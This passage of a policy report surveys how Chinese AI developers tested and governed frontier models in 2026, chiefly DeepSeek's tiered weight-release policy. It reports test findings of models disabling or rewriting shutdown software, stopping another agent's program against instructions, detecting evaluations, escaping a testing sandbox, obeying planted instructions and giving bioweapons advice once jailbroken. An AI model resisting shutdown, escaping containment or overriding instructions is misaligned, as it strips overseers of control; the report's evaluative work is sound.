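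Concordia AI reported that by May 2026 protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise is much larger than the earlier increases of 17% to 50%. The change of version might explain some of the difference, and the rise does not mean that these models crossed one of the Shanghai framework's red lines. Still, the announcement gives little reason to think safety had been keeping pace with capability.

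### Who follows the framework

No company appears to have publicly adopted the framework. On his Tsinghua University page, Zhou credits the first technical report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and says that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted it, but he names no company. DeepSeek has since set its own thresholds.

Some companies may use parts of the framework privately, as one developer's team did with METR's work. The laboratory also offers free testing tools, including a collection of more than 25 test datasets.

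The first report's results show why adoption matters. Most of the models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, so their developers should have strengthened protections and controlled deployment. The framework gave the laboratory no power to make DeepSeek or Alibaba do either, and it tested their models after the companies had published the weights.

The same institutions wrote the framework, set its thresholds and judged which models had crossed them. This is common among American companies too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, finds that the frameworks often don't state the reasons for their thresholds explicitly. An author who wants a reassuring result can set a threshold just above what current models can do.

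Some evidence suggests that the laboratory did not do this. It put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and admitted that it could not clear them on biology, and both results are unflattering to the industry. It also had less to gain from a lenient verdict than a company testing its own product. However, Concordia AI's platform is not a fully independent check on the laboratory, because Concordia AI helped write the framework and its technical staff contributed to the first report.

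### The laboratory and the four steps

The laboratory's claim is strongest for the third step, publishing a framework. In July 2025, thirteen months before Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the laboratory's framework set out thresholds and a duty to stop. But the framework only advises developers in general, which is weaker than a developer's promise about its own models.

The laboratory has also published more test results than most Chinese companies, covering 31 models in its two reports. All 31 came from other developers, so the reports did not cover the laboratory's own reasoning model, SafeWork-R1. They therefore show more about what outsiders can learn about a company's models without the company's help than about how the laboratory checks its own.

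In July 2025, research scientists from the laboratory signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety calling for red lines that others could verify. Their signatures did not commit the laboratory. Neither technical report is known to have led the laboratory, or any company whose models it tested, to delay or restrict a release.

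## DeepSeek from its first models to its release policy of December 2026

DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's o1 about eighteen months after its founding, and published rules for withholding a model from release almost two years later. Those dates make it look like the clearest case of a company that built powerful models first and turned to safety later, but the events between them fit that description less well.

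### A company founded to pursue AGI

DeepSeek started in July 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, with the aim of achieving AGI, according to 至顶科技's user handbook *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025). Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, explained this aim in interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, describing DeepSeek as a research company in no hurry to sell applications. He also said it would keep publishing its models, because he thought a strong technical community mattered more than secrecy. He talked far more about research, talent and openness than about the dangers of AI.

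Capability research therefore came first at DeepSeek almost by definition. But the company also started work on content safety early. A team was writing test cases by early 2024, months before V3. If DeepSeek neglected any kind of safety, it can only have been safety from severe risks.

### The safety evidence DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chatbot model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Its technical report on V3 covered the model's design, training and benchmark scores. Its first paper on R1 described a stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reported that this training made R1 refuse more questions and so score lower than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek accepted the lower score for safer behaviour, but it did not publish any measurement of what R1 could do for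 someone who got past the refusals.

Getting past them was not hard, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights under the MIT licence. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, this licence lets anyone modify the technology and use it commercially.

In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a revised paper on the model in Nature, this time with safety results. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating was much higher with the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its online service, but the moderate rating applied to people who downloaded the model. DeepSeek also warned that a user who got around R1's safeguards could obtain a workable plan for making explosives, and that further training could weaken those safeguards. The tests mostly measured whether R1 gave harmful answers, so they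 are much weaker evidence of how much it could help with a biological or cyber attack.

The same month, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for severe risks without sharing the results. The report relied on an unnamed source, so it is far from certain. If it is true, the company was studying severe risks more than a year before it published a policy on them.

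It also makes the lack of published safety tests for V3.2, released in December 2025, harder to interpret, since DeepSeek may have run some privately. Hashim, who noticed the omission, did not think V3.2 was likely to be dangerous. He argued in Transformer that some later model would be, and that a company has to find out which one before it publishes the weights.

DeepSeek said little about other subjects too. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company no points for disclosing how it acquires its training data. The lack of published safety tests may therefore partly reflect a general habit of saying little about anything except design and performance.

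DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026 and the official version, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August. It put the official version's weights on Hugging Face the same day, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026). DeepSeek called the model "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available" in its model card (a short document describing a model and its limits), which FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces.

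*DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that the model had mixed results on general benchmarks but did very well at detecting security flaws. On CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws that Zhipu also used, OhmyNews gives V4 Pro 0813 a score of 83.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 83.1. A company can present such a score as an achievement, but it is also a reason to check what an attacker could do with the model. SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had published a full set of severe-risk tests also applies to V4. Nor does DeepSeek seem to have published such tests for V4.1 Flash, which it released in September 2026 and updated on 17 October.

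### What outside testers found

Outsiders filled some of these gaps, usually after the model was in use. The American government's CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1's May 2025 update (R1-0528), and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. 聯合新聞網's *美國政府發布報告 指DeepSeek存在多重缺陷與風險* lists the main results.

R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. As an agent, it was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

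The evaluation had an obvious political purpose. CAISI called the Chinese models "adversary AI", and the American commerce secretary used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That is a reason to look for confirmation from testers with no stake in American policy, and DeepSeek's own admissions in Nature support the findings. CAISI later tested V4 as well and found that it did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not included in its technical report, among them a set of difficult hacking puzzles. DeepSeek's published scores may therefore have made V4 look closer to the leading American models than it was.

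Fangcun AI, a Beijing company that tests AI models, published an assessment of V4.1 Flash in late October 2026. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026) reports that two Tsinghua University institutes helped set up the company in January that year. Fangcun used 34 evaluations, five of them its own, to check whether the model could tell it was being tested, whether it broke rules when working alone, and whether it deceived or manipulated users. It also tested earlier V4 models and the September version of V4.1 Flash for comparison.

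The updated V4.1 Flash did better than the V4 models in several areas, including scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or gave it access to dangerous tools. In some tests it disabled software meant to shut it down, though it rarely did so when testers explicitly told it to allow a shutdown. In one long task it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

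The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* adds that Fangcun received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. According to the Global Times, the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the newspaper that the assessment was meant to highlight industry-wide problems rather than ones specific to DeepSeek. By Fangcun's count, developers put about 33.6 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) through the model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, before the results came out.

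DeepSeek's most important move before its release policy was to commission an outside assessment. Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* in late November 2026, three months after the model's release. The assessment covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no power to review or veto the findings. It compared the model with the April preview, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

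It found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight models and the best closed ones in all five areas. The results still included some causes for concern:

- **Cyber offence:** the model could help a user find and exploit flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology:** it beat human baselines on some tests, and could make certain laboratory work easier for people who lacked the knowledge.
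- **Chemistry:** it knew a great deal, but did not match the strongest models on difficult reasoning or hazardous compounds.
- **Manipulation:** its covert attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also refused harmful persuasion more often than its predecessor, though much less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control:** it had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long.

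The model's safety depended heavily on external filters. Attacks that adapted to its defences lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI therefore warned that a model with modest abilities could still be risky to deploy, especially as a download without filters.

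These findings are not especially flattering to DeepSeek, although a commissioned evaluator may be lenient towards a client to win more work. The bigger weakness is in the tests, because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised standard ones, especially those on shutdown. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) mentions a study by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, published the same week, which found the ability to recognise tests in leading Chinese and Western models.

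The table sets what DeepSeek published with its main models against what came afterwards.

| Model | Release | Safety evidence from DeepSeek at release | Main evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | No results on severe risks | Little specific to this version |
| R1 | January 2025 | Description of safety training, but no results on severe risks | Nature paper and CAISI's tests, September 2025 |
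| V3.2 | December 2025 | No mention of safety tests | Little specific to this version |
| V4 Pro preview | April 2026 | No full set of severe-risk tests | CAISI's capability tests |
| V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | No full set of severe-risk tests | Concordia AI's assessment, November 2026 |
| V4.1 Flash | September 2026, updated in October | None known | Fangcun's tests, October 2026 |

### How the December 2026 policy works

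On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on "systemic risks", its term for severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These areas are much the same as those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may have influenced the choice. Cheng Qian (2026) describes the document in most detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

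In each area, DeepSeek's tests are supposed to show, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last result depends on how people will access the model, since DeepSeek's filters protect only its own service.

For this reason DeepSeek decides separately whether to release a model's weights for download and whether to offer the model through its website and API (which lets other programs use the model). Exame explains that permission to offer a model online doesn't include permission to publish its weights.

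DeepSeek then puts the model into one of three tiers in each risk area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) states that an overall benchmark ranking does not decide the tier. The table below combines TechNode's and Cheng's accounts with Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
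|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against the red line, apply strict safeguards, test it without service filters, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | Analyse the model against the red line, record a safety margin below it and get the ethics committee's approval |

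The safety margin is the distance between DeepSeek's red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, the company will not release the model. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

To estimate a risk, DeepSeek records how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how uncertain both judgements are. It also records how much the model adds to what people can already do, and how much it contributes to a risk that builds up over many releases.

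The accounts differ on when DeepSeek has to test a model without service filters. Cheng lists such tests as a condition for L2, while TechNode describes them as a requirement for every model that DeepSeek might release for download. TechNode's version would be safer, because if DeepSeek tested a model only with its filters on, they might hide a dangerous ability and make the model look like L1.

DeepSeek relies on three layers of safeguards: careful selection of training data along with safety training, filters around its online service, and measures for open releases. In L2 it gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, so it cannot rely on the filters. The measures for open releases are weak, consisting mainly of a model card, a licence and rules on acceptable use, none of which would stop a determined criminal. After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research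 about its models and take complaints.

An AI ethics committee oversees all this. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary but does not have to.

DeepSeek also promised a model card with every general-purpose model. In each card, the company must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas, summarise the results, including any from outside, and explain why it decided to release the model. This would be a big change from V3.2. The company must also describe the training data, which would partly address Stanford's criticism.

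### A hypothetical model in two tiers

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at biology. It gives the model 100 tasks in each area and gets the following scores, all of them invented for this example:

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best frontier model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Biology | 60 | 80 | 45 | L1 |

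The new model's scores average 58.5, well below the best frontier model's 75, so it would not look especially dangerous on an overall ranking. Under the policy, however, the good result in biology can't make up for the one in cyber, and DeepSeek can't publish the weights until it has dealt with the L3 result.

DeepSeek therefore has to choose a red line for cyberattacks. Suppose it draws the line at a model that lets a criminal with ordinary skills shut down a hospital's network. Suppose also that it tests a model against ten simulated hospitals, and the model succeeds in four with its filters off and in none with them on.

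There is no safety margin for downloads, so DeepSeek must withhold the weights. The ten failures are encouraging for its website and API, but the company would still need to check whether users could get around the filters. It might reasonably approve the online service while refusing the download.

DeepSeek could then keep the model online only, publish an older version that is worse at hacking, or retrain the model to remove most of the hacking ability and test it again. If the new cyber score were 48, the model would be in L1 for both areas and DeepSeek could release it after the usual assessment, but security staff at hospitals would lose a useful defensive tool.

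### Thresholds that rise with rivals' models

Comparing a model with its rivals is practical because a company can run the same hacking test on its own model and on the best model already available, while nobody knows exactly what score makes a model too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek also doesn't have to rewrite the policy each time researchers replace an old benchmark.

Another reason for the comparison with open models is that if criminals can already download a stronger model, a weaker one from DeepSeek probably adds little danger. Keeping it private would then deprive researchers and businesses of it for almost no gain in safety.

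The weakness is that a model can move into a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model six months later that scores 75 on the same hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model, at 72, then falls below the strongest open model and moves into L1. It can still shut down four of the ten simulated hospitals, but DeepSeek no longer has to analyse it against the red line.

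Something similar could have happened with V4 Pro 0813. When it came out, it scored 83.3 on CyberGym, above the 77.2 of GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open model in June. Two weeks later, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had scored 84.5. On this test alone, and leaving aside other open models such as Kimi K3, V4 Pro 0813 would have been in L2 or L3 on 13 August and could have been in L1 by the end of the month.

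The Fable 5 score makes the classification even less clear. V4 Pro 0813 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, a leading closed model, but GLM-5.3, an open model, scored higher than both. The same score could have put V4 Pro 0813 in L3 for matching a closed model or in L1 for trailing an open one, depending on which models DeepSeek counted as the frontier. The three tiers are unambiguous only if the best closed models are clearly ahead of the best open ones in every area.

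A single benchmark should not decide the tier, and these CyberGym scores may not all come from identical test conditions. Concordia AI's broader assessment put V4 Pro 0813 below both kinds of rival in all five areas, so it would probably lead to L1. But DeepSeek chooses the tests, and it has an interest in high scores when it advertises a model and low ones when it assigns a tier. CAISI found a gap between V4's published scores and its results on other tests, which shows how much the choice of tests can matter.

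The effect would be worse if other Chinese companies adopted the same rule. They would all closely examine any model about to overtake the strongest open one, but once the least cautious company published a stronger model, the rest could follow with much lighter checks. The standard for the whole group would depend on that company.

This drift is more serious between L2 and L1 than between L3 and L2. A model that moves from L3 to L2 no longer needs a recorded safety margin, but DeepSeek must still analyse it against the red line and get the committee's approval. L1 models need neither the analysis nor the approval. DeepSeek could correct the problem by checking every model against a fixed red line and using the tiers only to decide how thorough the check should be. Its plan to record how risks build up over many releases might achieve part of this, if DeepSeek applies the plan with the same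 care to L1 models.

Relative thresholds can also become stricter in practice. Two days before DeepSeek published its policy, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would slow down to work on security and alignment, according to Cheng. If the frontier advanced more slowly while DeepSeek kept its pace, more of DeepSeek's models would reach L3.

### A safety margin recorded inside the company

DeepSeek has to document the safety margin for an L3 model, but only internally, for which it has some good reasons. A full account of how close a model came to carrying out an attack might show criminals which methods nearly worked. Publishing the test questions could also spoil them, because later models might learn the answers in training. And staff may write more frankly about their doubts if the document will not appear in the press.

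The policy does not seem to set a minimum margin, so outsiders can't tell whether the margin is large or trivial. In the hypothetical hospital test, one person might accept a model that succeeded in one simulation out of ten, while another might insist on no successes in a hundred, and both could record that they had found a margin.

According to Actualno, DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on international discussion that is still at an early stage. Few developers could claim a much firmer basis for theirs. But relying on judgement makes the choice of judges more important, and every permanent member of the committee works for the company. Some are from the product and operations teams, which presumably want new models released on time.

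The model card is a partial check because DeepSeek must publish a summary of the results and its reasons for releasing the model. To make the card useful, DeepSeek would need to state the red line and roughly how far below it the model was, without describing the attacks. It could also let an outside evaluator read the full record and publish an opinion. DeepSeek accepted much the same arrangement when it gave Concordia AI control over the November findings, although that assessment came too late to affect the release.

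Cheng concludes that the policy's real tests will be whether DeepSeek keeps running evaluations without filters, how it measures the safety margin, and whether it can contain problems that appear after release. She also finds self-improving AI especially alarming, because models that help build their successors might advance faster than people can control them. The policy does not list this as a separate risk area and covers it at most as a form of loss of control.

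### DeepSeek and the four steps

DeepSeek had taken three of the four steps by early December 2026. It signed the Chinese industry pledge in December 2024, a few weeks before it released R1. It published general safety results for R1 in September 2025, but Concordia AI published the first broad set of severe-risk results for a DeepSeek model, in November 2026. DeepSeek published a safety framework on 3 December. The text is only a summary, but it includes tiers, conditions for release and a named body that makes the decision, which is more than Zhipu appears to have published.

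DeepSeek has not taken the fourth step. It has not announced that it will keep any particular model closed, and it is not known to have delayed one because of risk. Zhipu had taken that step in August, although, unlike DeepSeek, it had no public framework.

If DeepSeek refused to publish a model's weights, it could be doing so for safety or for money. Inc. Russia points out that business customers who want DeepSeek's best models would then depend on its online service or turn to open models from Alibaba and Moonshot. DeepSeek could lose users this way, but it could also earn more from those who stayed. The reasons given in the model card would help outsiders judge its motive.

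DeepSeek's history supports the first part of the research-first claim, that capability research came before safety, if safety means work on severe risks. The company was building competitive models by January 2025, and the earliest sign that it was testing for such risks is the press report that September. The second part, that safety research came before governance, is harder to establish. DeepSeek signed a pledge before it published any substantial safety results for R1, and most of its known safety work consists of tests and training for its own products. Its framework came after those tests, but only about a week after the first broad public assessment of severe risks.

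## Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026

In the six weeks before DeepSeek published its release policy, three of its rivals launched models they had deliberately made less useful for cyberattacks. Moonshot did so in October 2026, and Tencent and Alibaba in November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The change is most surprising at Moonshot, whose technicians had told visitors that spring that safety research was "overrated".

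### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At first people could use the model only through Moonshot's service, but the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

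British and American government testers examined K3 during this interval. They published preliminary results on 23 July, finding that K3 was well behind the best American models in cyber skills but ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on Chrome's engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain full control of the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

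The testers also told K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so its limited skill was the main protection against misuse. A more capable successor would have less of that protection. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot went ahead and released the weights. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 newsletter article, thought the Chinese government had not looked closely at K3 before its launch and did not seem to monitor new models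 for cyber or biological capabilities.

### The sandbox escape and the Mindgard test

In August, researchers said that K3 had bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Unlike some American models that summer, it did not then attack other companies' websites. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident, according to the agency's report in the Indian newspaper The Tribune.

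A second problem became widely known at the end of September through a BBC story, which the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 carried as *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). In a test, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had persuaded two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations despite their safeguards. Nobody had reported a criminal using Kimi in this way, and Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would work in practice. The test is therefore good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but little evidence of how much the models could help someone make a weapon.

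Moonshot was slow to respond. Mindgard told the company about the weakness on 27 July, sent more details about a week later and published its report on 12 September. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which summarised the BBC's story, Moonshot asked Mindgard for more information only after the BBC had approached Moonshot for comment. It then began an internal review and talks with Mindgard. Moonshot welcomed independent assessment and said its models usually refused such requests in its own tests. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until the model answers.

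In August the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said it had yet to record a real attack using K3, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 thought hackers found K3 too expensive to run and preferred DeepSeek's models, which were cheaper and had few barriers against misuse. The expense of running a model of K3's size therefore gave some protection, but computing costs tend to fall and the weights remain available.

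### How Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks in which the model practised and received rewards. It kept the material that taught general programming.

Moonshot also published a comparison of K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On an internal benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Because the two versions were so similar, the removed data probably explains most of the difference.

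However, the reduction was modest. K3.1 Pro still scored higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but not reversed it. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It presumably meant the frontier set by all models, including closed ones. If so, Moonshot could release the world's best open-weight model for hacking as long as an American company had a better closed model. DeepSeek's later policy requires a closer examination of such a model.

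These measures deal only with cyberattacks. Moonshot does not seem to have published the results of its review or any new protection against the biological questions that Mindgard raised.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out data on building attacks on known flaws, reverse engineering and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

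Tencent offered weaker evidence than Moonshot that its approach worked. It said its security specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, and that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) gives no scores for either claim, and "higher" means little without knowing which model Tencent used for comparison. The company promised to publish a report on its safety tests later, along with the weights.

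Tencent had already released an early version of Hy4 for download in August. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, the company wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". That is a sensible way to find ordinary software faults, but a company can't recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. Tencent's statements about filtering concern the November release. If the preview was better at attacking systems, anyone who downloaded it can still use it for that.

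Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expressed more concern than appears in the model card. He told an audience in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm.

### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Like Tencent, it sorted its cybersecurity training data by purpose, keeping material on finding and repairing flaws and removing material meant to improve attacks. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company also gave the model additional training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

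Internal experts concluded that Qwen4-Max was much better at defence and safer against offensive use, and found no ability to cause large-scale cyber harm, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里巴巴發布新一代AI模型Qwen4-Max 成本降58%並強化安全防護*. The press coverage gives no score for the model's offensive ability before and after the filtering. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* reports a rise from 22.0% to 31.8% on a test of writing code that is both functional and secure. The rise shows that the model's own code has fewer vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show whether the model has become worse at attacking other people's programs.

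Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private. Three months earlier it had released the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, though only for a version limited to text. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that this was the first model in Alibaba's Max line with downloadable weights, so the company was returning to its usual practice with Qwen4-Max. It doesn't seem to have given safety as the reason, and it may have wanted to earn more from its best model. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk had observed in July that Chinese developers were already closing models to make money.

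Alibaba said it would release smaller Qwen4 models for download. Its filtering would matter more for these than for Qwen4-Max if it trained them on the same filtered data.

### Why removing the data matters more for open weights

If people get around an online service's filter, the developer can fix it the same day. A downloaded model runs without that filter, and users can train away its refusals.

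Removing the knowledge itself creates a more lasting obstacle. To restore the missing ability, someone has to collect suitable data, obtain enough hardware and retrain the model, which could deter an amateur but probably not a well-funded group. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains Moonshot's approach this way.

Even then, some of the ability remains. A model that understands programs well can work out some attacks without having studied any, which may be why K3.1 Pro still scored 81%. Li Xiaojian of the testing company Fangcun AI called the method "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said no existing method could remove all the risk. In a stronger test, outsiders would retrain the downloaded model on attack data and measure how quickly the lost ability returned. None of the three companies appears to have published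 such a test.

### The case that open models help defenders

Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small organisation might never get access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use for defence. Open models also let security teams work on confidential files without sending them to another company.

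The best practical example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, for which more restricted American models had been less helpful. Investigators often have to show a model the attacker's code and ask how it works. A strict filter may block this request because it resembles one from an attacker.

The same example also shows a drawback of filtering the training data. Tencent removed material on reverse engineering, which investigators use to find out what a hostile program does, and on penetration testing, which companies use to find weaknesses before criminals do. Hy4 may therefore be safer to publish than GLM-5.2 but less useful after a break-in, even though Tencent describes the remaining training as defensive.

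The example is a weaker argument for publishing every new model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and still worked, so defenders may not always need the most capable weights. Attackers benefit from open models too. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, acknowledges both uses. He and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, want more effort put into catching the people who misuse AI.

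### Whether a public problem came first

Moonshot acted after two public problems with its models. The sandbox escape is the more likely to have influenced K3.1 Pro because both concern cyber skills, but Moonshot has not said that the escape caused the change.

Tencent and Alibaba also had problems shortly before their releases. In October, researchers found that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service, Amap. Tencent said it was using the agents to test other companies' models, that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised tighter controls on the agents' internet access. Clubic reports that a locally run version of Alibaba's AI tried to send data to Beijing in late October. The French finance ministry had also stopped a trial of Qwen because its answers about China were too slanted.

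Clubic thinks Alibaba needed to repair its image after the data incident. This may explain why the company advertised its safety work prominently, but probably not the work itself, since developers normally choose training data well before a launch. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba appears to have changed course because one of its own models had helped with a serious cyberattack. However, incidents involving other companies' models, including the attack on Hugging Face, had given them plenty of warning.

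The government's export proposal came too late to explain the first of these changes on its own. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry published its draft on 16 October, eight days before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. The draft, which was not yet law, would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and might restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. However, developers often talk informally with regulators, so they may have known about the proposal before it was published.

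### The three companies and the four steps

| Step | Moonshot | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | Unclear | Signed in December 2024 | Signed in December 2024 |
| Publish test results for a named model | One cyber comparison for K3.1 Pro | Brief conclusions on Hy4, with a report promised | Brief conclusions on Qwen4-Max |
| Publish a safety framework | None known | None known with thresholds for severe risks | None known with thresholds for severe risks |
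| Change a release because of risk | Reduced cyber ability in October 2026 | Reduced cyber ability in November 2026 | Reduced cyber ability in November 2026 |

Alibaba and Tencent have general safety policies. Mint describes Alibaba's principles as covering reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent's framework as covering data, algorithms and operations. Neither description includes a level of risk at which the company would withhold a model.

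All three companies took the fourth step, but in a form that did relatively little harm to their business. They could remove attack data without delaying a launch or losing many customers, since most people don't use a chatbot to break into computers. Qwen4-Max was still the highest-ranked Chinese model in an early ranking by the evaluation platform Arena.ai, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026). Holding back a popular open model would have hurt their business more, and would have been stronger evidence that concern about risk could outweigh commercial interests.

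## How late the companies are, by date, age and capability

DeepSeek published a safety framework more than three years after Anthropic published the industry's first. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it looks less slow if we count from each company's founding, but it still looks slow if we count from when each company first had a powerful model.

### Twelve developers and the four steps

The table gives the earliest clear example of each step. Test results concern severe risks unless the entry says otherwise.

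| Developer | Pledge | Test results for a named model | Safety framework | Release changed because of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | March 2024 | September 2023 | 2022 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | March 2023 | December 2023 | February 2019 |
| Google DeepMind | July 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | No clear example |
| Meta | July 2023 | July 2024 | February 2025 | No clear example |
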